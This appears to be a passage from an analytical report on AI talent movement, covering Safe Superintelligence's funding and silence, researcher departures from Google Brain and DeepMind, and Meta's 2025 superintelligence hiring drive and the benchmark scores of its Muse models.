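Safe Superintelligence (SSI) describes itself as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people across a very broad range of tasks. The founders promised that product cycles would not distract them, and Sutskever ruled out selling anything before reaching that goal, as GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reported. By "safe" he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not the moderation of offensive content.

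SSI's founders intend to stay at the frontier, writing that they plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever had led a team devoted to controlling superintelligence and had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, partly over safety, before he left to build a superintelligence. Amodei had made a similar choice in 2020, but he planned to publish research and was soon offering Claude to customers, which gave outsiders some means of judging his progress.

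SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, and $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives these figures and adds $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, for a total of about $8 billion. Nvidia's contribution is uncertain because neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed the amount. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) also gives $5 billion, while The Insider, relaying The Information's source, says only that it was several billion. Other outlets put the total at $7 billion.

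SSI has stayed small. It had about 50 employees in July 2025, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported over 50 in August 2026. On the $8 billion figure, that is about $160 million per employee. Sutskever may have wanted a small team, or he may have had trouble finding people who met his standard and would turn down offers elsewhere. Either way, SSI could take on only a small fraction of the staff of a large lab that shut down.

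Gross, a co-founder and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left in mid-2025 to join Meta's new superintelligence unit, and Sutskever replaced him.

SSI has also depended on a competitor for its chips for most of its existence. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, had invested in the company. Google's cloud business had agreed to sell SSI access to TPUs, Google's AI chips, and SSI was using them for most of its research. Google had already backed Anthropic in the same way.

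The July 2026 agreement gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. The two companies said it would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude, and The Insider reports that this will happen within a year. Exame (2026) pointed out that the agreement makes SSI one of the few companies backed by both rival chip suppliers.

### The rumours of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 SSI had published nothing. In early August Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm, Atreides, has a stake in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to launch its first model that month.

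On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the developer. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traced how others then connected the post with Sutskever. One of them, Andrew Curran, passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training has finished, which current models largely lack.

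Globes reported the next day that a launch was expected by early the following week. It also quoted a researcher at the University of Toronto, who said that an unnamed company had let him try a model that seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years. The newspaper then described how SSI's technology apparently worked, based on his account.

Baker was the only one of these people who named SSI, and both he and Casado would profit if others thought highly of the company. SSI did not launch anything in August. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November the company had released no model, product, paper or demonstration in its 29 months. In August FutureSearch had put the chance that SSI would show the public anything before the end of 2026 at 38%, but by November it had cut this to 5%.

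### What two years of silence can show

SSI's founders said from the start that they would not release products, so the lack of a product is not a sign of failure. Anthropic also chose not to release its first model. Outsiders can't tell how SSI's progress compares with that of other labs.

Nvidia invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research, according to their joint announcement. Nvidia's engineers should be able to recognise a promising result, and several billion dollars is a serious commitment. But Nvidia also sells the hardware that SSI will use, and Globes expected the money to return to Nvidia through purchases of its processors. Nvidia could therefore reasonably invest with much less confidence in SSI than an investor with nothing to sell would need.

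Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", which implies that its results up to July 2026 came from experiments of modest size. If so, he spent the company's first two years, with $3 billion and the freedom to choose his research, on work that comes before building a frontier model. In its first two years, Anthropic raised about $700 million, finished its first Claude model and came close to releasing one.

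The comparison is not quite fair, because SSI had a different goal. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised by 凤凰网, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He thinks adding data and chips still helps, but that the next large advance needs new ideas, chiefly because models generalise much worse than people do. He also argued that SSI's shortage of computing power was smaller than it looked, since bigger labs use much of theirs to serve customers.

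Anthropic's founders, by contrast, scaled up a recipe they had helped invent. Their case tests whether people who leave a lab can take its existing ability with them. SSI is making a much riskier attempt to find a replacement for that ability with only a few people. A withdrawing lab's staff could attempt either, but only the first would let a rival catch up quickly.

As far as outsiders can tell, Sutskever's departure has so far left *s*, the speed-up a rival gets from former staff, at about 1 for every rival. He took his knowledge to a company that shares nothing with the other labs, not even papers. If all of a withdrawing lab's senior scientists did the same, rivals would gain almost nothing from them for at least a couple of years.

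Investors gave SSI $3 billion because of Sutskever's record, and they would not do that for an ordinary research engineer. But there is more money for research-led AI start-ups than there used to be. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such companies founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Some dozens of senior researchers from a withdrawing lab could probably raise money on similar terms, which would keep them and perhaps a few hundred colleagues away from the established rivals for a while.

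How long they would stay away depends on whether their companies catch up or give up. FutureSearch's central forecast is that SSI will have a frontier-class model around April 2031, nearly seven years after its founding, whereas Anthropic took a little over three. The forecaster says SSI is hard to predict, and the tenfold increase in computing power could easily lead to such a model sooner.

A larger company could also buy the whole team. Meta reportedly tried to acquire SSI in June 2025, and Sutskever turned it down. If he had accepted, Meta would have gained his knowledge and his 50 colleagues, and SSI's researchers would have had access to a very large supply of chips a year before Nvidia offered one.

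## Departures from Google Brain and Google DeepMind

Google had two large AI labs until 2023. Google Brain, started in 2011, was part of its research division in California. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014 and at first left largely to run itself.

Researchers have been leaving both labs for nine years, usually one or two at a time. Google never ran short of money and hired replacements throughout, so its history shows what a lab loses when famous people leave gradually. Google was also a mild case of a lab holding back, since for several years it built chatbots but would not release them.

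### The eight authors of the Transformer paper

In June 2017 eight people at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other large language model. Earlier language models mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer processes all the words together and calculates how relevant each one is to the others. Developers can therefore divide the work among many chips and train much larger models.

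All eight authors have left Google.

| Author | Left Google | First went to | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR | NEAR |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere | Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive | Inceptive |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Co-founded Character.AI | OpenAI |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-founded Adept | Nvidia |
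| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept | Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI | Sakana AI |

Neuron Makers' *Part V · The Transformer*, an amateur history of the field, lists the same first destinations. Only Kaiser went straight to a rival frontier lab. The other seven started companies. Vaswani and Parmar started Adept, then left to found Essential AI.

None of those companies became a frontier lab, and some never tried to. Inceptive designs RNA molecules for medicines. Polosukhin's company planned to build software that writes code, then turned to blockchains. Cohere trains large language models to sell to businesses and doesn't try to match the biggest labs.

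Seven of the eight authors appeared together at a 2024 event that NVIDIA described on its blog, and most of them had founded AI companies by then. Several have since moved to much larger ones. Parmar joined Anthropic around the end of 2024. Nvidia hired Vaswani and the rest of the Essential AI team in June 2026, a move Axios attributed to the expected consolidation of start-ups in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Shazeer joined OpenAI the same month. Google's frontier rivals now employ three of the eight, compared with one at the end of 2021, so some researchers who left for start-ups later joined a rival.

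Google had published the Transformer's design, so its rivals could use it without hiring any of the inventors. OpenAI built the first GPT on it in 2018, three years before Kaiser joined.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and was holding back some strategically sensitive ones for six months. The less a lab publishes, the more a rival can learn by hiring its staff. The careers of the Transformer authors, whose work was already public, therefore probably understate what a departing researcher could now take to a competitor.

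### The chatbot that Google would not release

The eight had different reasons for leaving. Uszkoreit wanted to apply neural networks to biology, and Gomez saw a business in selling language models to companies. Jones, the last to go, later complained that bureaucracy had made it hard to get anything done.

Shazeer left over Meena, a chatbot that he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, had built and wanted to release to the public. According to Financial Express' *Altman says he waited 10 years to work with Noam Shazeer*, Google's executives repeatedly blocked the release because they feared for the company's reputation. The fear was reasonable, since chatbots of that period made up facts and Google's search business depended on people trusting its answers.

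Google published a paper about Meena in January 2020. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented or historical characters. They opened it to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Google therefore withheld its chatbot out of caution for more than two and a half years, until its former staff and a rival released theirs within weeks of each other. OpenAI had developed ChatGPT without Shazeer's help, so the public would have had a capable chatbot at almost the same time if he had stayed at Google and kept quiet. In this case the race argument that others would carry on regardless was correct, and the movement of staff made very little difference.

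The departures did not stop Google from training large models. In April 2022, after seven of the eight authors had left, it announced PaLM, a language model with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Google's trouble that year was that its executives had chosen not to turn its research into a product.

### The merger of 2023 and the competition for chips

After ChatGPT came out, Google changed its mind about keeping Brain and DeepMind separate and merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist.

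*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes DeepMind as having been run more from the top than Brain, where researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision. Each Brain researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices varied with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

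After the merger, Google put most of its effort into one family of models, Gemini. It kept a pool of chips for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. Andrew Dai, a former researcher, told Bloomberg that one such training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up their work as a result. He also said that researchers who want more chips now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might be used in the next Gemini model. Google said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving computing power to its top priorities.

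The first Gemini models came out in December 2023. The largest followed in February 2024 and roughly matched GPT-4, a few weeks before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did. Google had invented the Transformer and designed its own AI chips. Anthropic was three years old and had a small fraction of Google's money, but it was led by people who had built GPT-3. The two companies reached GPT-4's level at almost the same time, which is good evidence that experience can make up for a great deal of money and hardware. However, the comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's achievement, because Google had only been trying in earnest for about a year.

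Some researchers left Google because their projects lost out when it concentrated on Gemini. Dai wanted to improve how models understand images, decided he could not get enough chips for it, and left to found Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo and on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He and his colleague Misha Laskin left in 2024 to found Reflection AI.

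Google tried to keep Anna Goldie by offering her more chips. She left anyway and founded Ricursive Intelligence with Azalia Mirhoseini, which raised $335 million. She told Bloomberg that her start-up has about as much computing power as Google had offered her, and that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

Goldie's experience partly answers the worry that researchers who leave a large lab cannot get chips. A well-known founder can buy enough for a research project, but training a frontier model takes far more, and none of these start-ups has shown that it can get that many.

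### Noam Shazeer's return to Google and his move to OpenAI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and improved its search engine's spelling corrector. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) notes that he left in 2009 and came back in 2012. He left again in 2021 for Character.AI.

Character.AI peaked at more than 20 million monthly users, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* But training its own models was expensive, and in August 2024 it made a licence-and-hire deal with Google. In such a deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires most of its key staff without buying the company. Google paid about $2.7 billion. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that De Freitas and part of the research team returned with Shazeer, and that Google wanted them to improve its reasoning models.

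Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI paid for more than Noam Shazeer's return, though press reports often describe the sum as the price of rehiring him. He owned an estimated 30–40% of the company and received between $750 million and $1 billion, according to IBTimes UK, so roughly two-thirds of the money went to other shareholders. Google also got a licence and a team that had worked together for years. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* cites a Wall Street Journal report that his return was a key motive for the deal.

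Character.AI kept its users and most of its employees, but about 30 of its roughly 130 staff reportedly moved to Google, mainly those who trained its models. The company soon stopped building large models and used other developers' models instead. This nearly fits the claim about withdrawing labs, since the people who had trained models at one company went on doing so at a much larger one. In this case, though, the company stopped training because its team had left, and the team left because Google had paid billions of dollars for the arrangement.

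At Google, Shazeer co-led Gemini's technical work with Dean and Oriol Vinyals. In November 2025, 15 months after his return, Gemini briefly overtook its competitors, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). IBTimes UK says he was widely credited with helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. His contribution is hard to separate from Google's other work in those 15 months, when it was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. After he left, The Decoder judged that Google's reasoning models still lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

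Shazeer announced on 17 June 2026, 22 months after returning to Google, that he was joining OpenAI. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that he had recently told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut their computing power in favour of another project. He did not publicly give this as his reason for leaving. He called the decision difficult and praised his colleagues. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which could make stock granted beforehand very valuable, whereas Alphabet, Google's parent company, had been listed for two decades.

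If Shazeer left mainly because his chips were cut, his case is more relevant to a withdrawal than Dai's or Goldie's. They wanted chips for projects outside Google's main effort and left to pursue those projects by themselves. Shazeer helped to lead the main effort, lost some of his chips and went to the company best placed to give him more. A lab that withdrew would take frontier-scale computing power away from everyone who worked on its main models. On this evidence, the people most used to having it would be the most likely to go to a rival for it. But this is only one case, and such a sought-after researcher can choose an employer more freely than most of his colleagues can.

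Huxiu reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, made Shazeer head of architecture research, which deals with the basic design of neural networks. The article argues that many researchers now see built-in weaknesses in the Transformer, including a poor ability to keep track of changing information, and are looking for something better. A new architecture would take a year or more to appear in a finished model, if it worked at all. Shazeer can help OpenAI sooner because he knows which ideas Google tried for Gemini and which of them failed.

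### The exits of summer 2026

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic, although a non-compete clause delayed his start. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed him to Anthropic.

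According to Axios, a rival would want such people even if it could read all their papers, because they have judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, and they attract other scientists. Adler and Pritzel's moves fit the last point, though the two may have moved for other reasons.

Nolan reports that Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers' careers, found that 13 of 29 named authors on the main AlphaFold paper have left DeepMind. The paper came out in July 2021, so this works out to about 11% a year over five years, no faster than the turnover SignalFire found among DeepMind's recent hires. The share is uncertain because the published paper lists 34 authors, and Zeki apparently left out five.

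The AlphaFold team had largely broken up inside the company. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors in the year to July 2026. Some went to Gemini projects, others to areas such as genomics and nuclear fusion, and others to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. A team can lose its shared knowledge through reassignment as well as resignation. If a withdrawing lab moved its staff to safety research, its model-building teams would break up in much the same way and would be less useful to a rival a year later.

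On 5 August Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Ghemawat had written much of Google's early computing infrastructure with Dean, and Le was one of the first researchers at Brain. Shazeer was already at OpenAI, so Gemini had lost all three of its technical leads in seven weeks. The same day, Hassabis handed the day-to-day running of DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

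According to The Indian Express (2026), the new company, Discovery Loop, intends to automate the cycle in which a researcher thinks of an experiment, runs it and learns from the result. It will first apply this to its own machine-learning methods, hoping to find better designs than the Transformer, and later to fields such as chip design and drug discovery. Vinyals said current models are not very good at coming up with new ideas to try.

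Google invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power for a year. The two companies also plan to research machine-learning infrastructure together. The Week's *Google* (2026) cites the New York Times' view that the founders seem to have left on good terms, and that venture funding and the chance to run his own company drew Dean away.

This was a sensible arrangement for Google, since it could not keep the four people. It holds a share of whatever they build and has some influence over them while they depend on its chips. They also did not go to OpenAI or Anthropic. A withdrawing lab could in principle make its senior staff the same offer, on the condition that they work on something other than frontier models. But Discovery Loop would be a poor example to follow, because its first aim is to speed up AI research, and a lab that had stopped out of caution would be paying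 its former staff to continue.

Most of the well-known people who have left Google lately have started companies. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left in early 2026 after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, with $1.1 billion from its first investors. Less famous people usually join other AI companies. By Zeki's count, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

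Start-up founders may not stay away from larger companies for long, either. In October 2026 Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI or increase its $800 million stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Constantin (2026), *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. One option was to hire the staff and take the technology without buying the company, which could spare Nvidia a lengthy regulatory review. Reflection AI is about two years old, and Character.AI was about three when Google rehired its founders.

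### What Google lost and what it kept

Google was struggling before the summer's departures. At a meeting in April 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster because Anthropic had pulled ahead, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. By August Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months, after internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Some people may have left because they expected Google to stay behind. Current and former staff told Nolan that the causes of the departures included frustration over Google's position in the race, low morale and large offers from competitors.

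Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a lab's best people become easier to hire when it falls behind, and losing them can put it further behind. A lab that chose to withdraw would fall behind permanently, so its remaining staff would feel a stronger pull to leave.

Hassabis has responded to worries about departures by saying that Google has the broadest research bench of any AI company. Zeki's figures partly support him. DeepMind still hires about two researchers or engineers for every one who leaves, and it is gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science.

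It is less clear whether DeepMind is losing language-model specialists overall. Nolan reports a net loss, because specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who arrived. Their number could still have grown if DeepMind hired more people than it lost. If 100 people left and 200 arrived, for example, it would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31, though their average experience might well fall. A broad research staff also protects DeepMind less if a few people make the most important decisions, and Gemini has just lost three of them.

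Google still has its code, chips and remaining teams, and it plans to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. It also owns part of Anthropic, which has hired more of the people who recently left DeepMind than any other company has.

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, at first with restricted access. Shazeer had left 15 weeks earlier and Dean eight weeks earlier. A frontier model takes many months to plan, train and test, so the two had probably made or approved many of the main decisions behind Argon. A strong result from it would therefore be weak evidence of how well Google can manage without them. A Gemini model planned and trained entirely after August 2026 would be a much better test, but one is unlikely to appear before 2027.

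## Meta's 2025 superintelligence hiring drive

In the summer of 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to return to the frontier of AI by offering enormous pay to researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs. It had money and one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but its newest models had disappointed. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who had experience but needed chips, Meta needed experienced researchers. If a frontier lab withdrew, many of its staff could end up at a company in Meta's position.

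### The stall after Llama 4

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, came near the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic on many tests. Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations (Fortune, 2025). Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest version, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark figures. An executive denied that Meta had trained its models on the test questions (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said after he left that the team had "fudged" the results a little. Meta also had no reasoning model, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba each had one.

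Departures had weakened the Llama team. By a press count in May 2025, only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, published in 2023, still worked at Meta. Several had gone to Mistral, a French lab that two of them co-founded. A shortage of chips is a less likely cause of the stall. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in early 2024 that the company would end that year with computing power equal to about 600,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time.

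Zuckerberg first looked for someone to lead a new effort. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 he sent a WhatsApp message to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other AI developers. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta. The money went to the company and its shareholders, not to Wang as pay. Wang had never run the training of a frontier model, but Zuckerberg chose him partly because he thought Wang could recruit people who had.

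On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that he was putting all of Meta's work on large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under Wang and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. The division took in the Llama teams, the AI product teams and Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the lab that LeCun had founded in 2013. It also included a small new group, later called TBD Lab, that would build the next generation of models. Zuckerberg wanted that group to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

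### Who came, and from where

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. Data Phoenix reports that he contacted hundreds of researchers over WhatsApp and offered packages worth millions of dollars. He also tried to buy SSI and the AI search company Perplexity. Both turned him down, but he hired SSI co-founder Daniel Gross.

Zuckerberg's memo named 11 new researchers and engineers. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) lists seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, which makes AI hardware. The table sorts the 11 by last employer and adds people whose moves the press reported separately in 2025. It leaves out executives, people who quit within a few weeks, and the many engineers whose moves no newspaper covered.

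| Last employer | In Zuckerberg's memo | In other press reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai, Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung, Yang Song |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Tianhe Yu, Cosmo Du, Weiyue Wang |
| Apple | | Ruoming Pang, Tom Gunter, Mark Lee, Bowen Zhang |
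| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | |
| Smaller companies | Johan Schalkwyk (Sesame) | Matt Deitke (Vercept) |

OpenAI supplied 13 of these 25 people, and Semafor also found that OpenAI had lost the most, followed by Google. If Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, who had worked at DeepMind until late 2024, are counted under Google instead, the totals are 10 for OpenAI and eight for Google.

The recruits from OpenAI knew how to build reasoning models, which Meta lacked. By Zuckerberg's descriptions, six of the seven in his memo had worked on OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. Rae had led pre-training for Gemini and, before that, DeepMind's early language models Gopher and Chinchilla. Zuckerberg was clearly hiring for specific knowledge, but he was praising new colleagues to his staff and may have exaggerated what each had done, and the o-series was the work of a large team.

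Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his employees bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior jobs were offered that much. Beyer publicly denied that he, Kolesnikov and Zhai had received such bonuses. Press reports put the package for Deitke, who was 24, at about $250 million over four years, and the package for Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, at more than $200 million. These are totals over several years, mostly in shares, and the recipients forfeit much of the money if they leave early. The figures come from rivals and anonymous sources, and nobody has published a contract.

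### Offers that researchers turned down

Dario Amodei decided not to match Meta's offers. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he said that Anthropic assigns each employee a level and pays everyone at that level the same. He thought it unfair to multiply one person's pay because Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. He said that many of his colleagues had declined offers, some without speaking to Zuckerberg, because they believed in Anthropic's mission.

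Amodei had an obvious interest in saying so, but the list of named hires supports his claim. Pobar, who had previously spent 11 years at Meta, was the only one of the 25 who came from Anthropic. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI, but nowhere near 13 times smaller.

Altman told OpenAI staff that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries" and hinted that the company was reviewing its compensation, according to a Wired report cited by Semafor. In August 2025, OpenAI responded with special bonuses for about 1,000 employees.

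Anthropic employees had both loyalty and money as reasons to refuse Meta. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September, so an employee who refused kept shares that were rising fast. The refusals therefore don't show where these people would go if Anthropic stopped, because they would then be choosing among Meta, other rivals, safety institutes and retirement, rather than between Meta and a lab they believed in.

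### Early exits, job cuts and Yann LeCun

Some of the recruits soon left. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI less than a month after joining. Within days of joining, Zhao reportedly threatened to do the same and signed the paperwork to return. Meta then made him chief scientist of the new division. Pang reportedly left for OpenAI after about seven months, despite his pay package.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta in October 2025 and was leaving by September 2026. He had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant and a new family of open models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). His reasons are unclear. Meta has kept hiring, and in August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

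Even a team whose members already know each other and their subject can fail to settle at a new company. In June 2026 Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and about four months later it let them go. A Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, he attributed the separation to different ways of working.

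In October 2025 Meta eliminated about 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL, across FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure. It spared TBD Lab, which kept recruiting. Wang told staff that a smaller division would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Exame, citing Fortune, reports that the core group building Meta's models has fewer than 200 people, probably closer to 100, and is supported by a much larger engineering organisation.

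The size of that group affects absorption, meaning how many new arrivals an employer can put to use. Meta could have afforded hundreds more researchers but chose not to hire them. If 600 people from a withdrawing lab applied in the same month, Meta would probably take a few dozen for the core group and might offer some of the others supporting jobs. Other labs run larger research teams, so the group's small size is partly Wang's preference.

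In November 2025, soon after the cuts, LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after 12 years, to found a company. He had won the Turing Award for his early work on neural networks, and he had long argued that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. Meta was now making them central to its plans, and he had begun reporting to Wang. His company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and is developing "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data how the physical world behaves. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and several of LeCun's former colleagues from FAIR joined him.

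Like the Google researchers who lost chips to Gemini, LeCun left because his employer favored someone else's line of research. He continued his own with outside money. Rival frontier labs gained nothing from his departure that they could use in their next language model.

### How soon Meta caught up

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about 10 months after the first recruits arrived and a year after Llama 4. Meta kept the model's design and code private, unlike Llama's, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

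The most useful independent scores are in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) and the company's later reports. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on the major models and combines the results in an index. Meta gave it early access to Muse Spark, but Artificial Analysis ran the tests. It sometimes replaces old tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Muse Spark scored 52 in April and 43 on the version in use by July, although the model had not changed.

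Each row of the next table therefore uses a single version. The rivals' April scores come from *Life After Llama*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The following three rows use Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October scores come from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Months are counted from mid-June 2025.

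| Meta's model | Release | Months since first hires | Meta | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 10 | 52 | 53 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 13 | 51 | 60 | 59 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 14 | 54 | 61 | 59 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 15 | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 16 | 56 | 58 | 53 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 57 in April, so Meta began five points behind the leaders. The gap grew to nine points in July, after Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models, and was back to five in September. A more expensive setting of Muse Spark 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use, scored 62.

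Another measure of the gap is how old a rival's model was when Meta matched it. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released at least three months earlier. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about eight weeks old, and OpenAI began to roll out its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the next day. In about 15 months, Meta had gone from a stall to within a couple of months of OpenAI, close to what Zuckerberg had promised.

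Meta's position depends on the test. The first Muse Spark was weak at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. It scored 1,427 on a test of realistic office work, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 1,709 on a revised edition of that test, and most of Meta's gains over the summer came from this kind of work. Keeping up is also difficult. The version that scored 62 in September scores 36 on a newer index, just below the median of 38 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*.

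### New staff, chips or published methods

Meta recruited researchers, bought more chips and reorganised its teams in the same period, while other labs kept publishing useful methods. Meta has disclosed little about how it built its models. For Muse Spark 1.1, it withheld the size, architecture, training data and methods, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Outsiders can only look for signs of how much the hiring, chips, reorganisation and outside research each contributed.

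Meta spent far more on computing power than on the reported pay packages. It planned capital spending of $64–72 billion for 2025 and $130–145 billion for 2026, compared with $28 billion in 2023. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's three-year plan for AI in the United States at more than $600 billion. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained the October models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta found that the new models handled unfamiliar tasks better than the older Muse Spark trend predicted, and it attributes this to their larger, stronger base models, which need more chips.

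Most of the people who built that infrastructure were not 2025 recruits. Santosh Janardhan, who ran it, had been at Meta since 2009, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). A start-up that hired the same 25 researchers would have had neither the infrastructure nor the people who built it.

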